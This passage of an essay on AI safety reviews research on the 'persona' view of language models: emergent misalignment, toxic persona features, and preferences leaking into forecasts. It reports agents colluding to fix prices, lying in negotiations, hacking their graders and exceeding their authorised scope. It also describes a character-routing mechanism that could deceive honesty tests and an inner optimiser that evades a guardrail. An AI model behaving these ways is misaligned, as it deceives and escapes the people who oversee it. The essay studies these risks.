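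In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The model seems to have inferred the period in which the Assistant lives, much as Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor to infer the hidden circumstances behind a text.

The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the rates ranged from 16.67 to 35 percent across several models and subjects. These rates are lower than one would expect if training were exact conditioning, because an ideal reasoner that saw thousands of such examples would be almost certain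 that the character was malicious. However, a malicious character need not show its malice in every answer.

Researchers have also looked for the character inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team studied versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had misaligned, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. According to Marks and colleagues' account of the study, one "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. The model behaved worse when the researchers turned this feature up and better when they turned it down. In ordinary pre-training documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

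A feature that researchers find by examining a misaligned model could be a by-product of the training rather than a cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of internal directions before any misaligned training. It then intervenes on those directions and makes matching interventions on random ones for comparison. This supports the claim that narrow training uses something already in the model, as the persona view requires.

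Other results are more mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* examined the 200 features with the largest and smallest changes and found that most had no apparent connection with alignment, but concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, the same kinds of feature grew stronger in every model, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity weakened. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Its alignment scores before training predicted this much less reliably, with only some signs of a positive correlation.

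A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objects that the persona view could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, the commenter argues, so if the model had stayed friendly, the view's supporters would have said that it had correctly inferred an incompetent programmer. One of the post's authors replies that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. The commenter answers that poorly trained developers write code with similar security flaws every day. To the commenter, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file seems less excusable, though people sometimes use it just to make error messages go away, and the bird names are harder to explain. The author then estimates that about a sixth of the training examples contain the file-access command when the user hadn't requested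 it.

The commenter is right that predictions made in advance would be more convincing. The experiment with directions identified before training comes closer to this than the earlier work did. But all these experiments involve a fairly small amount of narrow training, where we would most expect a model to reuse what it already has.

### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

Marks and colleagues also describe a test in which a post-trained model stopped behaving like a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation in which the user says that a coin flip will decide the Assistant's next task. The Assistant will get a probability puzzle of a kind the model prefers if the coin lands heads, and will be asked to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result, so the model has to continue the user's words.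 It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, which combined five preferred tasks with five that the model tends to avoid and swapped heads and tails. The base model usually gave each side about 50 percent, the correct forecast for a coin toss. Post-training had therefore made the forecast worse by tilting it towards the outcome the Assistant would like. This is a reason to worry about using the model as an oracle, because its forecasts about more important things might tilt in the same way.

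One possible explanation is that the whole model has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Another is that those preferences leak into every character it writes. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which things go well for the Assistant. This last explanation preserves the idea of conditioning, but the model would then be predicting a world that differs from ours in a way nobody asked for. Marks and colleagues conclude that describing fine-tuning strictly as conditioning is somewhat too strong.

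Other observations suggest that today's assistants are still predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the features in a post-trained model were new. Evidence on whether post-training teaches new skills is mixed. Models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, but small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

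Marks and colleagues therefore set out a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often illustrate this idea with a monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. The possibility in between is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks.

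A router that chooses which character a model simulates could deceive users even if none of the characters lied. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose information stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Bob when someone mentions the Olympics and as Alice otherwise. Bob's denial is sincere, so a test for dishonest characters could miss the deception. Anyone who relies on the persona view to make an assistant safe therefore has to check how the model chooses its characters as well as the characters themselves.

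### Agents scored on results

The disagreement matters most for agents, because their training rewards results. Marks and colleagues report that when developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profit in a simulated business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Agents have also engaged in reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended work. The scenario *AI 2027*, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' post, describes how OpenAI's researchers caught models hacking the system that graded them, partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. During 2026, developers also reported that some agents had exceeded their authorised scope in tests.

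A persona could explain much of this behaviour. People have written plenty about ruthless traders and programmers who cheat on tests, and a model might be predicting an Assistant with that sort of character. Alternatively, training on results could have produced a general tendency to do whatever scores well, leaving the persona mainly as a style of writing. In the discussion, one of the post's authors says that power-seeking and gaming evaluations could arise either way, and that current evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations well.

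The commenter who quoted *AI 2027* expects a gradual change. In that scenario, developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, but training for long tasks then distorts how it interprets those words. It stops treating a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest, and later accepts lying if the task requires it. The commenter would still call the result the Assistant, but thinks the distinction between the Assistant and the model is breaking down as reinforcement learning makes the model "quite different" from a text predictor. The author suggests that a future agent might descend from a persona without resembling any character in the training text, just as the forelimbs of different mammals no longer look like those of their common ancestor.

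Marks and colleagues say the persona view did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. They describe this as an intuition, not a measurement. They also point out that networks with no pre-training have learned to play chess at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona. More post-training will create more opportunity for it to come from somewhere else.

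*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that selecting a persona has worked well so far, but argues that the persona theory does not fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future. It says that Anthropic appears to be relying on the theory to keep superintelligent systems safe, and considers this risky.

The older objections to oracles depend less on whether the goals belong to a persona than on what training rewards. janus expected a base model to have no preferences about the effects of its words, because those words had no effects during training. An agent's words and actions do have effects during training, and its score depends on those effects. A persona trained this way can learn to influence the people or programs that grade it, just as any other agent could. An agent that runs programs and sends messages also falls outside the 2012 definition of an oracle.

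### A system meant to remain a predictor

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI to give people a very capable system without training it on results in this way. The latest paper on it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), makes a formal safety argument and presents the system as a descendant of oracle AI. Earlier researchers looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas Bengio's group wants to train one that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

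They don't think a base model is good enough for this, because a system that learns to imitate people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In the forum where a quarter of the replies name Sydney as Australia's capital, a base model learns to say Sydney a quarter of the time. Their system, Scientist AI, would learn from the same kind of text but record each reply as a fact about a person, such as "this poster wrote that the capital is Sydney". It would treat "the capital is Sydney" as a separate hidden statement and estimate its probability, given everything people have written and measured.

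The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, all the data)

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can estimate the probabilities of intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, that an "Explainer" proposes. This would let people ask direct questions about the world, such as whether a safety method works. Hubinger and colleagues could not do this with an observation conditional, which could be used to ask only what a report about the method would look like.

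Training must also be consequence-invariant. It may use only a fixed dataset and the starting assumptions, and it may not reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. This also rules out choosing between versions by their accuracy in use, so a newspaper could not keep whichever forecaster had made banks behave most predictably. If more than one forecast would make itself true, separate code, rather than the Predictor, chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, though somebody still has to decide which outcome is preferable.

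A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it says nothing. Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.01 with the answer and 0.001 without it. The difference in log-odds is

ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 2.3

If the developers have set the limit at 1, the system withholds the answer.

The obvious objection is that training might still produce an inner optimiser, a network with a goal of its own that makes good predictions while it waits for an opportunity. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger on many related questions, in a coordinated way that gets past the guardrail. They argue that very few possible networks would do this at any given level of accuracy, and that consequence-invariant training has no reason to seek those networks out. Their main theorem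 has the form

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training begins, dangerous networks make up at most a share R of the networks at any given level of training loss, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

These figures are invented, and the strength of the reply depends on the real ones. The argument for a small R depends on coordinated errors being a rare coincidence. But a single goal inside the network could produce all of the errors together, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a deceptive agent's goal might be quite simple. If training favours simple networks, C could be large even though nothing in training rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires a limit on this kind of accidental concentration. They give reasons to expect one but don't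 prove that a real training process would stay within it.

Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 argument lists what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but does not give a finished method. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from the nonprofit behind the project, proposes experiments to test the assumptions but gives no results.

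LawZero wants to use the Predictor to suggest hypotheses to researchers and as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. It is also working on agents built around the Predictor. Separate code would choose these agents' actions, and the guardrail would check them. The safety argument does not cover these agents.
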